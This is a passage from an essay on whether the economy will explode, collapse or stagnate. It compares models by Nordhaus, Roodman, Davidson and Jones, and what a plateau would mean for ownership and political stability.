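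A plateau would also make ownership more important. While the economy grows, everyone can gain at once, which Murphy thinks has spared societies from deciding how to share resources more fairly. When growth stops, one person can gain only if another loses. In Nordhaus's model, nearly all income goes to the owners of machines by the end of a boom. If growth then stopped, a society might keep whatever distribution it had reached, so how it shared the gains during the boom could matter for centuries.

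The same worry applies to political arrangements. Cold Takes' *Most Important Century* suggests that technology such as mind uploading could lead to a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation that is "deeply unfamiliar from today's vantage point." But slow growth alone does not make a civilisation stable, since agricultural empires rose and fell for thousands of years while output hardly grew.

### An unstable economy or a slow one

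Roodman instead infers from the models that any system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable. Without random shocks, his equation combines growth that rises with size and a small, steady loss, and at one size the two cancel. An economy slightly above that size keeps growing, and one slightly below it keeps shrinking. When Roodman let output feed back into labour, capital, education and technology together, each of them either rose to infinity or decayed towards zero. He concludes that the economy may one day spike, plunge or do something in between.

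His case for an explosion is stronger than his case for a collapse. In the equation he fitted to history, losses are so small that an economy as large as today's is nowhere near shrinking. Output collapses only in the simulation where he added natural resources that production uses up. But an explosion would need machines to restore the feedback that the demographic transition broke, while a war or a pandemic could cause a collapse without any feedback, at any growth rate.

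Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible too. *This can go on*, a reply to Karnofsky, describes a future between stagnation and explosion, in which growth slows to 0.2–0.5% a year and continues for 25,000 years, until people can reach another galaxy. If each economy of today's size needed as many atoms as a human body, our galaxy would have enough atoms to support growth of about 0.39% a year for that long. (The post gives 0.26%, but its assumptions imply 0.39%.) At 0.2% a year, the economy would double every 350 years, and the post estimates that an invention as important as the computer would arrive about every 500 years. Its author admits that this estimate has no rigorous basis.

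A slowdown in growth would also have large effects. If income per person grows by 2% a year until 2200, people will be about 31 times as rich as today. In Jones's example of a shrinking population, they would never be more than about 1.6 times as rich as today, so the gap would be about twentyfold. By comparison, a decade of 30% growth in output would make an economy about 11 times as large as one that kept growing at 2%. The slowdown would open the larger gap, but it would take 174 years, and nobody would see a revolution in any single year.
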